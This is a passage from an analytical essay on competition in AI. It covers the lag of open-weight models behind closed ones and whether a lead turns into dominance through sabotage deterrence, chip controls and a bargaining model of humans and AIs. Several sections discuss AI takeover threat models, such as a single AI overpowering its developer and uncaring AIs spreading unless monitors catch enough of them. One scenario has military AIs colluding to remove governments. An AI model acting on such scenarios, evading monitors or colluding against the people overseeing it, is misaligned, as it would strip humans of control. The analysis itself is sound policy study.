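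Other comparisons give longer delays. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put them four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. The delay may look shorter on public tests because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

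The gap was much wider in the early days of chatbots. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. They matched GPT-4o that December, after about seven months. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Followers have matched each leading model in turn, but the leader has stayed ahead. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

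The gap in capability can grow even if the delay in months stays the same, so we need to measure both. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the leading models. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap may have grown slightly, but a change of one month and one point is too small to show a trend. Like Elo ratings, the index has no natural zero, so an 8-point lead can't be converted to a percentage.

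These comparisons leave out models that companies use but haven't released. If a company uses its best model for three months before selling it, and an open developer releases its own immediately, a public gap of three months is really a gap of six months. If the open developer also holds its best model back, the real gap is less than six months. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were found using unreleased models, so the models on sale show only part of what the leaders can do.

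The hidden part of the gap may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The most common reason was that selling such a model would help competitors. Computing power is also limited, and one researcher estimated that $100,000 of it might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models because they need revenue to satisfy investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

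The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the leader and its closest rival, which is usually another company with closed models. In June 2026 Cotra described ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable".

### From a lead to dominance

AI could lead to several kinds of dominance. A single AI system could overpower everyone, including its developer. A developer, or the government that controls it, could use AI to overpower everyone else. Or AI systems as a group could come to control most of the world's resources, even if they were evenly matched.

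In her essay on companies and nations, Cotra worries that a single developer could become dominant. If one company is a few months ahead when AI research speeds up sharply, the armed forces might come to depend on its AI while the AI remains loyal to the company. To prevent this, Cotra would require developers to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, and to have controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check that developers complied. She is less keen on keeping several companies level, because a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety.

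In a comment on the essay, a reader named Linch thought governments would more likely take over AI companies, wholly or in part. That would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but whoever controlled the government would then have the same capabilities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very fast takeoff would make it harder for any developer or state to dominate, because people would be more likely to lose control of the AI. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't make dominance less likely, because the AI would dominate instead of its owner.

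Weisiger's point that military strength doesn't guarantee political control applies here too. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds two examples, the American failure in the Vietnam War and North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted contact. The island is weaker evidence than the war, because nobody has wanted anything there badly enough to use serious force. Mateusz is also asking whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and an AI or a ruler without scruples wouldn't be limited by that concern.

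Weaker rivals can also combine. If strength simply adds up, five followers at level 1 are stronger together than a leader at level 2, and in the growth model they always will be if k is 1 or less. If k is 1.5, the leader overtakes all five together after 0.94 units of time, or after 1.14 if there are ten followers. Sharing research would help them much more. If the five could merge into a single developer at level 5, the feedback that favoured the leader would favour them instead. But they would have to merge early, and any member might leave if the leader offered it a good enough deal. Sytsma's simulations leave out alliances, which is a reason to think they overestimate how often a leader becomes unbeatable.

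States can respond more forcefully, by sabotaging any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state could start by spying, then covertly interfere with a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because data centres are hard to hide or defend. Building one underground would cost far more and take three to five times as long.

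Sabotage works best against a project that depends on a few large, visible buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the number of machines a developer needs, so the threat of sabotage would delay progress without stopping it. If AI also made projects harder to hack, missiles would be the only option left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a war. Deterrence also does little to stop one company from overtaking another in the same country, because companies can't threaten to attack each other's data centres.

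A leader may depend on rivals or suppliers for its hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI is, and few companies can make those chips. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. The companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four, but only one would justify the leading developers' very high valuations. As with price competition, the developer with the best model may not keep most of the value.

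Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In some of Sytsma's simulations, the follower responded with a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, once the leader had five times its income. At medium strength, these measures prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 68% of the cases in which AI progress did not feed directly on itself, but in only 6% of those in which it did. Control over hardware is therefore a strong check on a leader that grows through sales and investment, but a weak one on a leader whose AI is rapidly improving itself.

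### What competition among AIs does for people

If no developer or AI gets far ahead, people might hope to benefit from the competition, as customers do when companies compete. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows how far competition could protect people from AIs that don't care about human welfare.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. With human help, the AI produces a certain amount from each unit it keeps. Without it, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount. If people get a share s, the AI is better off cooperating only as long as 1 − s is greater than θ. The most it would give them is therefore

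s = 1 − θ

An AI that would produce 40% as much without people as with them would give up as much as 60% of the resources to keep their help. If several such AIs bid for human cooperation and people can work with only one of them, the bidding raises the human share to 60%, the most that any amount of competition can achieve. At that share, the winner is no better off than if it had lost.

This result doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI a thousand times as productive would offer people the same share if it lost the same fraction of its output without them. People lose their bargaining power when AIs can produce just as much without them. This may happen as AIs become more capable, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it.

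A small share of resources could still leave people better off than before AI, because AI would make resources more useful to them. If each unit became ten times as productive for people, they would need only a tenth of the total to be as well off as before.

| AI's output without people | Largest share people can get | Compared with life before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Better |
| 80% | 20% | Better |
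| 90% | 10% | The same |
| 95% | 5% | Worse |
| 100% | None | Worse |

The last column assumes that competition among AIs gives people the largest possible share. An AI without competitors could pay people less, and AIs that are copies of one model might bargain as a single party. Competition among people also reduces their share, because if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until none has any bargaining power. People keep that power only if a group the AI can't replace, such as an alliance of chip suppliers, controls something essential, and that group may keep most of the benefit for itself.

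People could also keep a share of the gains by threatening to harm an AI, for example by destroying its data centres. But if the harm they can do stays the same while the AI's output grows, the threat matters less and less to the AI.

Once AIs no longer need people or fear them, people's share depends on whether the AIs care about human welfare, and competition can then shrink that share. Suppose caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources, uncaring AIs leave them nothing, and each kind multiplies in proportion to the resources it keeps. Uncaring AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least 10% of their resources. If monitors take 30% of the resources of each uncaring AI they catch, catching half of them makes the expected loss 15% and they die out, while catching only a quarter makes it 7.5% and they take over.

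Mohseni assumes, without proof, that AIs will need people less as they become more capable. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing. An AI that could get everything it wanted without using human resources might also leave people alone. But if AIs do become independent of people, people could lose out even when no AI or developer has a lead. In one scenario Cotra describes, the AIs that run the American and Chinese armed forces want different things but cooperate to remove both governments from power.
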